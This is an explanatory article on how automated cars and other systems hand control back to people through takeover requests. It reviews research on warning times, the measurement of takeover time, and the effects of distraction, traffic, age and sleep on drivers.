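# Takeover requests: how automated systems call a person back to the controls in an emergency

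## How an automated system hands control back to a person

A takeover request is the signal by which an automated system tells a person to take control. Some cars, aircraft and industrial plants run without help until they reach a situation they were not designed to handle, and then someone has to take over, sometimes within seconds. The request may be a tone, a light, a message on a screen, a shake of the seat, or a combination of these. Engineers and psychologists were already writing about the problem in control rooms and cockpits in the early 1980s. Research on cars has grown steeply since about 2010, and most of it uses driving simulators.

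### A takeover, second by second

The standard definitions for automated driving come from *J3016* (2021), published by SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers. In one of its examples, a car driving itself through a freeway traffic jam reaches a crash scene that the system cannot handle. The system therefore issues a takeover request, and the person in the driver's seat steers around the wreckage.

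Suppose the car is travelling at 60 km/h, or about 17 metres a second, and the nearest wreck is 150 metres ahead. The driver is reading a message on a phone. The system detects that the scene lies outside its operational design domain, the roads, speeds, weather and traffic its makers designed it for. It sounds a tone and displays a message while it continues driving. Half a second after the alert, the driver looks up, and by a second and a half has both hands on the wheel and a foot over the brake. The driver sees a stationary car across the lane and a gap to the left, checks the mirror, decides to go left, and turns the wheel three seconds after the alert. In real takeovers these stages overlap, and a driver may still be working out the scene while reaching for the wheel.

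If the car holds its lane and speed, it reaches the wreck nine seconds after the request. Those nine seconds are the time budget. The takeover time is the three seconds between the request and the driver's first deliberate control input. The six seconds left over are the takeover buffer:

Time budget (9 s) = takeover time (3 s) + takeover buffer (6 s)

The numbers in this example are invented but typical. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and, for ten experiments, subtracted the takeover time from the recommended time budget to find the buffer. Takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds and the buffer 6.00 seconds. The recommended budgets ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. The driver has to finish braking or changing lanes within the buffer. At 120 km/h, the car would cover the same 150 metres in four and a half seconds,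 so a system that slows the car when it issues the request gives the driver more time. SAE International describes a car doing this after one of its radar sensors fails.

Takeover times have a long tail of slow drivers that averages don't show. Liang and colleagues tabulate an experiment by Melcher and colleagues in which the median driver took 3.5 seconds and the slowest took 6.7. The time budget was ten seconds, so the slowest driver had 3.3 seconds left to deal with the hazard.

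At a second and a half, the driver in the example has both hands on the wheel but little situation awareness, or understanding of what is going on. The human factors researcher Mica Endsley divides situation awareness into three levels. *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), a U.S. Air Force report from her time as the service's chief scientist, uses the same levels. Perception is noticing the stationary car ahead and the van in the mirror. Comprehension is understanding what they mean for someone trying to get past, which is that the car blocks the lane and the van is gaining. Projection is anticipating that the van will fill the gap in two seconds. A driver who gets no further than perception can react quickly and still steer into the van.

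A person can take over quickly and still control the vehicle badly. Takeover quality is how well the person controls the vehicle after taking over, and researchers measure it by braking, steering, distance to hazards and crashes. Liang and colleagues counted 38 indicators in the literature and found no accepted criterion. Researchers disagree even about the minimum time to collision, which is how close, in seconds, the car came to hitting something. Gold and colleagues treated a longer minimum as a sign of a good takeover, but Radlmayr and colleagues objected that drivers often achieve it by braking abruptly.

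### Two readings of takeover time

The three-second figure in the example depends on when timing stops. The usual reference is *Road vehicles — Human performance and state in the context of automated driving* (2020), a technical report from the International Organization for Standardization that researchers call ISO 21959. Liang and colleagues give its definition of takeover time as the time from the takeover request to the start of manual driving. Some researchers say manual driving starts when the driver is back at the controls, with hands on the wheel or a finger on the button that ends the automation. Others say it starts with the first deliberate input, which they usually detect as more than 2 degrees of steering-wheel angle or more than 10% of brake-pedal travel.

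The driver by the wreck took either 1.5 seconds or 3 seconds, depending on what is measured. Adding a constant won't convert one figure into the other. Liang and colleagues cite two studies in which the time to get hands and feet into place hardly changed between takeover scenarios, perhaps because the movement is close to a reflex. The time to a deliberate input includes working out what to do, so it can increase when the scene is complicated. A laboratory that timed only hand movements might therefore conclude that a busy road doesn't slow drivers, even though timing their steering could reveal a delay.

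The same problem affects large summaries. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies and counted braking, steering or a button press as the end of the takeover, so their average of 2.72 seconds combines times measured to different end points. Liang and colleagues compared it with an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four vehicle manufacturers reported, and attributed the gap to the difference between simulators and real cars. They may be right, but different end points, or drivers who were already watching the road, could also produce a gap of that size. A takeover time is hard to interpret without the thresholds at which a driver's input counts as an intervention, and ISO (2018), in an earlier edition of its report, advised researchers to describe those thresholds in full.

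### Level 2 and Level 3

The driver by the wreck had every right to be reading, because the car was operating at Level 3. SAE International grades driving automation from 0 to 5. At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout and deal with whatever the system misses. At Level 3 the system does all of the driving within its operational design domain, including the watching. The driver may look away but must respond to a takeover request. (At Levels 4 and 5 the system can bring the car to a safe stop by itself, so nobody has to be ready.)

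SAE International describes a Level 3 driver as "receptive" and compares this state to noticing a fire alarm, which a person can do without having monitored it. This only works if the alarm goes off, so a Level 3 system has to recognise its own limits. It also has to be able to keep driving for at least several seconds after the request. SAE International doesn't define "several", so regulators set a timetable in UN Regulation 157.

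A Level 2 driver can't count on an alarm. ISO describes "silent" failures, in which the system reaches a limit without recognising it. In ISO's example, a Level 2 car follows invalid lane markings through a construction zone, and only a driver who notices the error can correct it. Even when a Level 2 system issues a request, it may switch itself off at the same moment, which leaves the driver practically no time budget.

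The two levels therefore need different interfaces. At Level 2, the interface has to keep the driver watching for the whole trip, because the takeover may begin with the driver noticing something. At Level 3, it has to reach a person who is absorbed in something else, and the car has to keep driving itself for the seconds until that person is ready. If nobody responds, some Level 3 systems can perform a minimum risk manoeuvre, an automatic stop, but the definition of Level 3 doesn't guarantee one in every situation. Some Level 3 takeovers also start without a request. When a tyre bursts, for example, SAE International expects the driver to feel the car pull to one side and take over.

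The levels apply to whichever feature is switched on, and a single car may offer a Level 2 feature and a Level 3 feature on the same journey. They also describe the role that the designers expect of the driver, whatever the driver is doing, so someone who reads a phone at Level 2 is still officially supervising. An interface that leaves any doubt about which level is active makes it more likely that drivers will stop watching the road when they are still expected to supervise.

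### Why people who only supervise lose track

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that supervising an automated system is close to impossible. She wrote mainly about process plants, where operators watched automatic controls and stepped in when something went wrong. Bainbridge observed that designers automated every task they knew how to automate and left the rest to people. The remaining tasks were monitoring and emergency takeover, and automation had made both harder.

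Bainbridge drew on laboratory studies of vigilance, going back to 1950, showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. An operator therefore cannot reliably watch the plant for long, so it needs an automatic audible alarm. But somebody then has to notice when the alarm is broken, and that person faces the same half-hour limit.

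Takeovers fail partly because skills decay. An experienced operator who has spent months only watching may control the process like a novice, overshooting the target and making the process swing above and below it. The operator then can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from the original fault or from a clumsy correction. The automation also hands over control mostly when something is wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual.

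An operator called back to the controls also lacks a picture of what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the plant. An operator who has to act quickly can "only do so on the basis of minimum information".

The half hour surely doesn't carry over to cars, because a driver who looks up can see much of what matters through the windscreen and mirrors, and most drivers still get regular practice by hand. But the order of events does carry over, since someone who has not been in control must act before the picture is complete. Bainbridge advised that failures that unfold within a few seconds and without warning need a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build the process if engineers can't supply one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. For somewhat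 slower failures, Bainbridge allowed that people could gain time with thoroughly practised responses, given frequent training on a realistic simulator. Most ordinary drivers, unlike airline pilots, do not train in simulators.

Endsley reached a similar conclusion by studying situation awareness. People who oversee automation fall "out of the loop", so they are slow to detect a problem and then slow to understand it well enough to step in. *Autonomous Horizons* gives three causes. Interfaces often provide little feedback about the system's state, vigilance drops after as little as 30 minutes, and people take in less information when they receive it passively than when they use it to control something. A display's designer has full control over only the first of these causes.

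In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), Endsley described an "automation conundrum" in which, as a system becomes more reliable, the people overseeing it become less aware of the situation and less likely to be able to take over when they must. Better automation isn't necessarily more dangerous, because a more reliable system also needs fewer takeovers. We need data on each system to know whether that outweighs people handling them less well. But a long record of smooth operation is little help in predicting how the next takeover will go.

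### What the interface has to do

Although an interface can't make up for the ten minutes a driver spent on the phone instead of watching the road, it can help the driver take the right action sooner. To do this, it has to get the driver's attention, show what is wrong, and offer a control that works immediately. A design can do one of these well and still fail at the others.

A takeover alert has to reach a person whose eyes and hands are elsewhere, so a tone or a vibration has an advantage over a light. Bainbridge thought that any rare event that people must notice quickly needs an alarm, and possibly "alarms on alarms", but warned that too many flashing red lights will confuse people more than help them. If an alarm only gets the driver's attention, the driver will be alert but won't know where to look.

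Showing what is wrong matters because the same tone could mean a crash ahead, a dead radar sensor or a faded lane line, and these call for different actions. Where the explanation appears also matters. SAE International gives the example of a simpler, Level 1 steering feature that loses a camera and switches off. A message appears in the centre console at that moment, so a driver who reads it looks away from the road just when they have to steer. Automation can also hide trouble by compensating for it. Bainbridge described control systems that hold a drifting process steady until it is beyond control, and concluded that "automatic systems should fail obviously". For example, a car that quietly steered against a slow puncture would surprise its driver when it handed back control.

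ISO lists braking, accelerating, steering and dedicated switches as the usual ways to override or turn off the automation. Drivers reach for the wheel and the brake anyway, which makes these convenient controls for taking over. Each needs a threshold. If it is too low, a stray knee can accidentally turn off the automation, and if it is too high, the driver has to struggle against the system to steer. ISO also allows a system to delay giving up control until conditions are safe for manual driving. This protects against an accidental touch but uses up part of the takeover buffer when the touch was deliberate. After the system gives up control, the driver may steer and brake worse than usual for a while. ISO calls this the control stabilisation phase, and it can begin while the car is still steering around the wreck.

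## Five or seven seconds of warning: a driving-simulator experiment

A company building an automated system has to choose how many seconds of warning to give the driver, and the figure researchers use most often is seven. It comes largely from Gold, Damböck and colleagues' *Take over!* (2013), a simulator study by the Technical University of Munich and BMW. The team wanted to know how early a car has to call back a driver who isn't watching the road. The answer also affects the hardware, because a car can't issue a request until its sensors have recognised the problem. At 120 km/h, every extra second of warning means the sensors have to see another 33 metres ahead.

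### A blocked lane at 120 km/h

Thirty-two BMW employees, with an average age of 28, rode in a moving simulator built around a complete car. The automation steered, controlled the speed and overtook slower traffic on a three-lane freeway. The researchers told the participants that the system was flawless and that they could ignore the road until it signalled them to take over. To keep their eyes busy, the participants worked on a standard visual search task in bursts of 30 seconds, half of them on a handheld tablet and half on a screen in the centre console.

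After about 14 minutes, during one of these bursts, a tone sounded and an icon lit up in the instrument cluster. At the same moment the car in front, which had been blocking their view, swerved into the middle lane and revealed crashed vehicles in the right-hand lane. Half the participants were five seconds from the wreck and the other half were seven seconds away. They could stop or go round it through the middle lane, which the researchers had kept clear. The automation switched off as soon as they steered or braked.

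Another 13 employees drove the same road by hand, with no tablet or tone, and saw the wreck five or seven seconds ahead. The researchers excluded four of the 32 drivers using automation because eye tracking showed the crash scene had already caught their attention. That left 15 drivers with five seconds of warning and 13 with seven.

Drivers with five seconds made their first deliberate input after 2.10 seconds on average, and those with seven after 2.89. Until then the car kept going at 33.3 metres a second, so the times convert directly into distances:

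| | 5 s of warning | 7 s of warning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the wreck at the request | 167 m | 233 m |
| First deliberate input | 2.10 s | 2.89 s |
| Distance covered by then | 70 m | 96 m |
| Distance left | 97 m | 137 m |
| Takeover buffer | 2.90 s | 4.11 s |

Drivers usually braked before they steered. The five-second group began braking after 2.06 seconds and steering after 2.27, and the seven-second group after 3.10 and 3.65. The earlier steps differed much less between the groups. In averages Gold and Bengler published in 2014 for the same two time budgets, drivers first looked at the road after 0.7 and 0.9 seconds and first touched the wheel after 1.5 and 1.8. If those averages describe the same drivers, the five-second group took about 0.8 seconds to start steering after touching the wheel and the seven-second group took about 1.9, so most of the extra delay went into deciding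 what to do.

### Why the quicker drivers did worse

The five-second group reacted 0.8 seconds sooner but was still 40 metres closer to the wreck when it did. Stopping from 120 km/h in 97 metres takes a steady deceleration of about 5.7 m/s², compared with 4.1 m/s² in 137 metres. Steering is even more sensitive to time, because the sideways acceleration needed to cross one lane rises with the inverse square of the time available. A driver who has 2.90 seconds instead of 4.11 needs about twice as much.

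Gold and colleagues found that drivers given the shorter warning also saved time by glancing at the mirrors and looking over their shoulders less often. Three drivers in the five-second group were so overwhelmed that they came to an unnecessary full stop or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Only a minority of each group checked the blind spot, so a car there could have caused a crash with either warning. The researchers also took braking as a sign that drivers were short of time, because slowing down gives them more time to think. With the longer warning, more drivers steered round the wreck without braking, and none of the manual drivers who saw it seven seconds ahead braked.

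Ranking the warnings by takeover time alone would therefore favor the five-second one. But the evidence that seven seconds is better than five is weaker than its influence suggests. Peak acceleration averaged 6.81 m/s² with five seconds of warning and 5.67 m/s² with seven, a difference that could easily be due to chance in groups this small (p = 0.42). The difference between automated and manual driving was much larger. Drivers who had been driving manually all along averaged peaks of 2.89 m/s² with five seconds and 1.78 m/s² with seven, which are less than half and about a third of the corresponding figures for automated driving.

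Part of that contrast arises because drivers coming out of automation start responding later. Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022) point out in *It’s about time!* that most such experiments reveal the hazard at the moment of the request. Drivers using automation then spend their first second or two looking up and finding the wheel, while manual drivers can respond at once. This delay is enough to make the manoeuvre harsher, regardless of how automation affects the driver's awareness.

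Lateness doesn't seem to explain everything, though. The drivers using automation who got seven seconds of warning had 4.11 seconds left when they acted. Manual drivers who saw the wreck five seconds ahead had slightly less time left, about 3.8 seconds (excluding one who moved before the wreck was visible), but used about half the acceleration, presumably because they already knew what was around them. That manual group had just five people, so the result is only a hint that seven seconds doesn't restore a distracted driver's situation awareness.

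In later experiments, too, hurried takeovers were mostly worse. Huang and Pitts (2022), in *Takeover requests for automated driving*, found that drivers given a shorter warning took over faster but less well. The gain in speed can be tiny. Liang and colleagues list average takeover times from that experiment of 1.75 seconds with four seconds of warning and 1.79 with seven. In *Multimodal Takeover Request Displays for Semi-automated Vehicles* (2021), an experiment with 24 people playing an online game, participants reacted fastest with a three-second warning but found it demanding. With even less warning, drivers run out of time. According to iMotions, which makes software for behavioural research, few drivers in an experiment by Mok and colleagues got past a hazard safely with two seconds of warning, whereas most managed it with five or eight.

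### Taking over when nothing is wrong

Taking over to avoid a wreck behind another car is hard, but many handovers will be routine, because the car is approaching its exit or the end of the stretch of motorway it can handle. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, measured how long people take when nobody is hurrying them. Twenty-six drivers travelled at 70 mph in a simulator, once while watching the road and once while reading *National Geographic*. Every 30 to 45 seconds a recorded voice asked them to take control or to give it back, and the researchers told them to comply only when they felt safe.

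Eriksson's doctoral thesis, *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving* (2017), gives the full spread of takeover times. Drivers who were watching the road had a median of 4.57 seconds and a range from 1.97 to 25.75. Drivers who were reading had a median of 6.06 seconds and a range from 3.18 to 20.99. At 70 mph, the slowest takeover, by a driver who was watching the road, took about 800 metres.

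The 25-second figure shows when a driver chose to take over, not how long people need, because the driver had no hazard to avoid and permission to wait. The timing also ended when the driver pressed a button on a tablet in the centre console, whereas Gold's team timed steering and braking. Requests came at least every 45 seconds, so drivers had little time to lose track of the traffic. A driver who has been reading for half an hour might respond more slowly, or more quickly because the request is less of a nuisance.

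The study does show that a seven-second warning can turn a routine handover into a small emergency. The median driver who was reading would have had less than a second left. In the University of Southampton's announcement, *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), Eriksson warned that such short notice could make drivers swerve, change lanes suddenly or brake hard. These manoeuvres may be necessary to avoid a crash, but otherwise they endanger other people. Drivers can often be given more time, because a digital map can show an exit or roadworks long before the car's sensors detect them. According to the thesis, a short warning has no benefit when the car had the information minutes earlier.

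Stanton argued in the same announcement that designers should design for the full range of response times rather than the mean or median. Taken literally, this gives them no fixed target, because a larger sample will almost always include someone slower than 25.75 seconds. The thesis mentions a more practical convention from ergonomics, designing for the middle 90% of people. The system still needs a plan for drivers outside that range.

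### Where the other recommended budgets come from

Seven seconds is only one recommendation among several. The review by Liang and colleagues gives an average buffer of six seconds, but that figure partly reflects the range of times researchers tested, so it isn't a measured human requirement. In eight of the ten experiments behind the average, the time budget that came out as best was the longest one tested, or longer still. Gold's team tested five and seven seconds and suggested at least seven, Dogan and colleagues tested four and eight and suggested eight, and Wu and colleagues tested up to 15 and suggested 15.

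Speed accounts for some of the spread. At 72 km/h, the five seconds suggested by Mok and colleagues covers 100 metres of road. At 60 km/h, Wu's 15 seconds covers 250 metres, only slightly more than Gold's 233. The review also cites Tanshi and Söffker, who found seven seconds suitable between 100 and 130 km/h but too long at 80. Researchers also define success differently. Wan and Wu tried warnings of up to 60 seconds and settled on ten because they wanted takeovers to be efficient as well as safe. Older drivers in a study by Yin and Pan preferred 45 seconds to 15. UN Regulation 157 also sets a minimum of ten seconds, but the experimental results don't converge on that figure.

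### Fitting the budget to the driver

If drivers, speeds and scenes vary this much, any fixed time budget will be too short for some takeovers and needlessly long for others. Liang and colleagues propose that the car instead predict how long the driver will take and add a buffer the designer has chosen beforehand. An alert driver on an empty road might get eight seconds, and someone engrossed in a film in heavy traffic might get eleven. The buffer would make up for some of the error when the prediction is wrong.

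The same team tried out the idea in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025). Fifty-seven people each made nine takeovers in a simulator at 100 km/h, always with seven seconds of warning, while the researchers varied the traffic and the difficulty of a memory task. Denser traffic made drivers brake harder, steer more sharply and feel less safe. The memory task increased their sense of risk and brought them closer to a collision, but didn't clearly change how hard they braked or steered. After each takeover, drivers moved a slider to show how much more or less time they would have liked. Their preferences fitted a line:

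Preferred time budget = 0.86 × takeover time + 6.14 seconds

A driver who takes two seconds to respond would like 7.9 seconds in all, and one who takes five would like 10.4. The researchers simplified this into a rule that adds 6.35 seconds to takeover times of up to three seconds and 5.30 seconds to longer ones. Time budgets set by the rule were 13% closer to what drivers wanted than a fixed seven seconds was.

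This is weak evidence for adapting the time budget. The researchers compared their rule only with a fixed budget of seven seconds, and drivers generally wanted more than that, so a fixed budget of nine might also have come closer to what they wanted. No driver in the experiment experienced an adaptive budget.

The finding that people drove best with buffers of five to six seconds has a similar weakness. Since every budget was seven seconds, the drivers with long buffers were the ones who had responded quickly, and they may have been better drivers or had easier traffic. To find out what a longer buffer does, the researchers would have to assign buffers of different lengths. The team's own review also suggests that slower takeovers need longer buffers, but the slower drivers in this experiment wanted slightly shorter ones.

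The car has to make this prediction before it issues the request. The review lists possible inputs: sensors that measure the road and traffic, cameras that follow the driver's gaze, sensors in the wheel and pedals, and wearable devices that track heart rate. It describes the traffic, wheel and pedal data as well tested, and cameras and wearables as less settled. A good prediction of how quickly the driver will respond may still be a poor guide to the buffer. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), situation awareness helped most in predicting quick, reflexive responses, while the driver's spare mental capacity mattered more for how well the takeover went.

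The calculation is also circular, because takeover time depends on the budget. Suppose a designer takes the 2.10 seconds from Gold's five-second group, adds a six-second buffer and gives drivers 8.1 seconds. With more time, drivers will respond later and use up part of the buffer. Takeover time rose by about 0.4 seconds for each extra second of warning between Gold's two groups. If it kept rising at that rate, the designer would need a budget of roughly ten seconds to leave a six-second buffer. That estimate extrapolates from only two points, and the rise surely levels off. In Wu's experiment, takeover time rose from 2.07 seconds with a three-second budget to 3.47 with 11, and then fell to 3.08 with 15. Still, a model trained on drivers who had seven seconds could underestimate how long they will take when they have twelve.

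Adaptation also requires spare time, which an emergency may not allow. When a car ahead swerves and reveals a wreck, the system can't give a slow driver three more seconds unless it brakes or has longer-range sensors. Liang and colleagues accept this and intend their framework mainly for situations that aren't urgent. But in those situations the car could often give every driver a long warning and skip the prediction, so the case for adaptive budgets depends on whether a long warning does any harm.

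### Whether a request can come too early

The review proposes that takeovers follow an inverted U, improving as the time budget grows beyond what the driver needs, levelling off, and then slowly getting worse. When the budget is too long, the handover drags on, and drivers who look up and see nothing wrong may treat the request as a false alarm and ignore it. The curve is a hypothesis, and Liang and colleagues call for experiments to quantify it.

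The rising side has plenty of support, but the falling side has much less. The review cites Huang and Pitts for the danger of false alarms, but their experiment compared warnings of four and seven seconds, neither of which is early. Drivers given a long warning don't seem to let most of it pass before taking over. In an experiment by Payre and colleagues that Eriksson reviewed, drivers with 30 seconds of warning took over after an average of 8.7 seconds in one event and 6.8 in another.

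The most direct evidence comes from a test-track study by Pipkorn and colleagues. Volvo employees rode for 30 minutes in a car that seemed to drive itself, while a hidden driver controlled it from the back seat. The takeover request came 9 or 18 seconds before the car would have reached a stationary balloon car, and always before the vehicle in front moved aside to reveal it. Drivers looked up, put their hands on the wheel and switched off the automation about equally fast with either warning. Those with 18 seconds then braked earlier, some before they could see the obstacle, and nobody crashed.

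This counts against the idea that drivers will ignore a request because the road looks clear. It is weaker evidence about habit, because each driver met one such obstacle and a real danger followed the warning. A commuter who gets a request every morning and then sees 18 seconds of ordinary motorway may learn to finish reading the page before responding. Testing that would take weeks of repeated requests, most of them uneventful.

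Splitting the request into a signal to get ready and a later signal to act might avoid the problem, because the system wouldn't have to present a distant exit as an emergency. The gap between the signals still has to be chosen carefully. In an experiment by J. Zhang and colleagues, cited by Liang and colleagues, drivers preferred a gap of seven seconds, and with nine they paid more attention to what they had been doing before.

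## Phones, video and closed eyes: what 129 takeover studies found about distraction

How much warning a driver needs depends partly on what the driver is doing when the request comes. The largest body of evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who gathered 129 studies, with 4,556 participants, of people taking over from an automated car after a request or a sudden event on the road. Most of the studies were published since 2015. They reported 520 mean takeover times, one for each combination of task, warning and traffic tested. These averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79. The slowest mean comes from an experiment by Politis and colleagues that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so it mostly reflects how long people will wait when they can.

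### Three estimates of one effect

Zhang's team analysed the data in three ways. They first compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, such as takeovers with and without a tablet in the driver's hands. Because nothing else differs between the two conditions, it is reasonable to attribute any delay to the tablet. Holding a phone or tablet added 1.33 seconds on average. The weakness of this method is that each comparison used only 4 to 17 experiments.

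They then correlated the 520 means across all the studies with 18 features of the experiments, such as the drivers' age and the kind of warning. The 108 conditions with a handheld device averaged 3.61 seconds and the 371 without one averaged 2.54, a gap of 1.07 seconds. This comparison uses far more data, but the experiments with handheld devices also tended to be less urgent, and drivers take longer when they aren't hurried.

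The third analysis, a linear mixed-effects model, estimated the effects together and gave each study its own baseline. It used the logarithm of takeover time, so each factor multiplies that time. Holding a device made takeovers 26% longer, which raises an urgent takeover from 2.15 to 2.71 seconds and adds about 0.9 seconds to an unhurried one.

The three methods agree that holding something slows people down. They disagree about the amount by more than a factor of two, so 1.33 seconds is better read as the top of a range than as a constant to add to every time budget. The same caution applies to the other within-study comparisons:

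| Comparison | Average change in takeover time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Handheld device | +1.33 s | six or more studies |
| Hands-free visual task, against no task | +0.29 s | six or more studies |
| Eyes closed, against alert with no task | +1.19 s | four or five studies |
| Other traffic, against none | +0.49 s | four or five studies |
| Longer time budget, against shorter | +1.35 s | six or more studies |
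| Second takeover, against first | −1.00 s | six or more studies |
| A request, against none | −0.58 s | six or more studies |
| Sound, against light alone | −1.41 s | four or five studies |
| Vibration, against light alone | −1.41 s | four or five studies |

The significance test that Zhang's team used depends on the number of studies. If a factor had no effect, five experiments would still all point the same way about 6% of the time (2 × 0.5⁵), so five can never reach the usual 5% threshold. Sound and vibration have a large advantage over light, which makes sense for drivers who are looking elsewhere, but the evidence for it here is thin.

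The effect of a longer time budget has little to do with distraction. Zhang's team explain it with the psychologist Heikki Summala's distinction, made for ordinary braking, between how fast drivers can respond and how fast they want to. When drivers have more time, they check the mirrors and adjust their seating position first. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) cites earlier meta-analyses in which each extra second of warning lengthened takeover time by 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, compared with about 0.4 seconds in Gold's experiment. At the lower rate, a designer who wants to leave a six-second buffer needs a time budget of about nine seconds instead of ten.

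### Why a phone in the hand costs more than a film on a screen

A driver holding a phone has to put it down before taking the wheel, or steer with one hand, while a driver watching a film on a dashboard screen can look up and reach for the wheel at the same time. In a separate experiment, Zhang and some of the same colleagues found that moving the arms from the task to the controls took longer than noticing the request and working out what it meant, especially when the arms had far to go.

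Later reviews ranked the tasks in the same order. *Overall Effects of Non-Driving Related Activities' Characteristics on Takeover Performance* (Shi and Bengler, 2022) covered only Level 3 experiments and expressed each effect as a fraction of the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual times vary. Having to put a task away slowed takeovers by 0.63 standard deviations, and a visual task slowed them by 0.33 compared with a non-visual one. If individual times have a standard deviation of about one second, as they do in many of these experiments, having to put something away adds roughly 0.6 seconds, which is close to the estimate from Zhang's mixed-effects model and about half the within-study figure.

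*Non-driving-related tasks and drivers' takeover time* (2024), a meta-analysis of 42 papers, sorted tasks by whether they occupied the eyes, ears, hands or mind. Tasks that occupied the eyes, mind and hands delayed drivers more than those that occupied only the eyes and mind. All three reviews found that occupying the hands lengthens the delay, although they classified tasks differently. They aren't independent confirmations, because they drew on overlapping literature.

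Zhang's team concluded that drivers shouldn't use handheld devices if a takeover could be urgent, and that a mounted display would be safer. Shi and Bengler also suggest giving drivers somewhere to put down a book or a drink quickly. These changes are cheap, and they reduce the delay caused by holding something, which is larger than the delay caused by looking at a screen.

Hands-free tasks may still make a takeover more dangerous. In Zhang's model, neither listening tasks nor mentally demanding ones clearly changed takeover time. But the analysis covered only time, and Zhang's team note experiments in which drivers under a heavy mental load responded quickly and then braked or steered violently. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites an experiment by Agrawal and Peeta in which mental stress led to riskier and rougher takeovers. A driver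 on a difficult work call may therefore take the wheel as promptly as one doing nothing, but then handle the car worse. Shi and Bengler complain that many experiments report only reaction times, so nobody can yet rank tasks by takeover quality as they can by time.

### Traffic can matter more than the task

Some of what looks like distraction is the difficulty of the road. Körber and colleagues (2016) tested younger and older drivers at 120 km/h with seven seconds of warning, in three densities of traffic, either with no task or during a phone conversation. These are the average takeover times across the two age groups, calculated from figures that Liang and colleagues tabulate:

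| | Light traffic | Medium traffic | Heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No task | 2.5 s | 3.4 s | 3.5 s |
| Phone conversation | 2.7 s | 3.5 s | 3.6 s |

The conversation added about 0.15 seconds on average. Going from light to heavy traffic added more than 0.9 seconds, and nearly all of that increase came between light traffic (at most ten vehicles per kilometre in each lane) and medium traffic (ten to twenty). A driver in medium traffic can no longer assume the next lane is empty and has to check before moving.

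Traffic delays the driver's first input by almost a second and also fills gaps that the driver might have used. With seven seconds of warning, a driver with no other task has about 4.5 seconds left in light traffic and 3.5 in heavy traffic. Changing lanes in the shorter time takes about 1.7 times as much sideways acceleration, even if there is a gap in the right place.

Körber's effect is larger than the average of 0.49 seconds in Zhang's within-study comparisons, and one of the older experiments, by Shen and Neyens, found that drivers took over no more slowly in more complex traffic. The result probably depends on whether the other vehicles block the driver's path, which a long queue in the opposite direction wouldn't do. Still, a car's sensors can count nearby vehicles much more easily than its cameras can judge how absorbing a phone call is, so traffic is a practical reason to issue a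 request earlier.

Age mattered surprisingly little. Körber's older drivers were no slower than the younger ones, and Zhang's team found no consistent effect of age in six experiments, some of which compared people in their twenties with people around 70. Older people have slower reflexes, but Zhang's team suggest that they may also be more cautious and take over promptly even when they don't have to, or may get less involved in their tasks. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, however, older drivers were slower when they had plenty of time and a text to read, taking 4.33 seconds compared with 3.61 for younger drivers. It seems too early to say that age doesn't matter, particularly for drivers over 80, whom researchers have rarely tested.

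### The slowest drivers

An extra 0.3 or 0.9 seconds on average can matter even when drivers have seven seconds to take over, because the driver most likely to crash is the one who takes far longer than average. Conditions that raise the average usually delay the slowest drivers even more. Across 397 conditions, Zhang's team found a correlation of 0.82 between the mean takeover time and its standard deviation.

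Körber's younger drivers with no task took an average of 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic (standard deviation 0.97) and 3.32 seconds in medium traffic (standard deviation 1.44). The average driver took 0.74 seconds longer in medium traffic, but a driver two standard deviations slower than average would have gone from 4.5 seconds to 6.2, leaving less than a second to get round the obstacle.

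This arithmetic is probably too optimistic, because takeover times have a longer tail on the slow side than a symmetrical bell curve. The averages also leave out drivers who never respond, since they have no takeover time to measure. Zhang's team say their analysis can't establish a safe time budget, because a crash may come from an extreme case such as a driver who has fallen asleep. They asked researchers to publish every individual takeover time along with the averages, which would let others study the tail directly.

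### Drivers who doze

Most takeover studies provide little information about tired drivers. Zhang's team wanted to include drowsiness and the length of the automated drive in their analysis but couldn't, because many experiments hadn't recorded them. Liang and colleagues distinguish drowsiness, a strong inclination to sleep, from fatigue, which can occur without sleepiness and can come from hard mental work or from watching for a long time with nothing to do. According to *When Context Dominates* (2026), a long automated drive can cause fatigue by itself, so after an hour of smooth automation a driver may be in worse condition to take over than at the start.

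The extra 1.19 seconds for closed eyes comes from only a few experiments, and people can close their eyes without sleeping. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* (Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people did sleep. Twenty-four volunteers came to a driving simulator in the evening after about four hours' sleep the night before. The car drove itself while they lay back at 45 degrees, with electrodes on their scalps to record how deeply they slept. After 20, 40 or 60 minutes, the seat came upright, a warning tone sounded and a voice told them the automation would switch off in 30 seconds. They took over by pressing a button on the steering wheel, on a straight road with no other traffic.

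Drivers who woke from the lightest stage of sleep took over more slowly than drivers who were already awake. Those who woke from deeper sleep were only slightly slower, and that difference was statistically uncertain, but they made more errors once they were driving. Judging by takeover time alone would therefore have been misleading about which group was more impaired. The researchers couldn't assign people to a stage of sleep, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

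Recordings from the deeper sleepers may explain why they could press a button promptly and still drive badly. Their brains kept producing the slow waves typical of sleep, while their heart rates rose. Tomzig and colleagues think the higher heart rate reflects stress at having to act before they were properly awake. They advise against waking anyone from deep sleep to drive. If it can't be avoided, they recommend allowing enough time for the person to recover first. Aviation guidelines recommend 15 to 20 minutes between a pilot's nap and a return to duty, which is much more warning of a hazard than a car's sensors can give.

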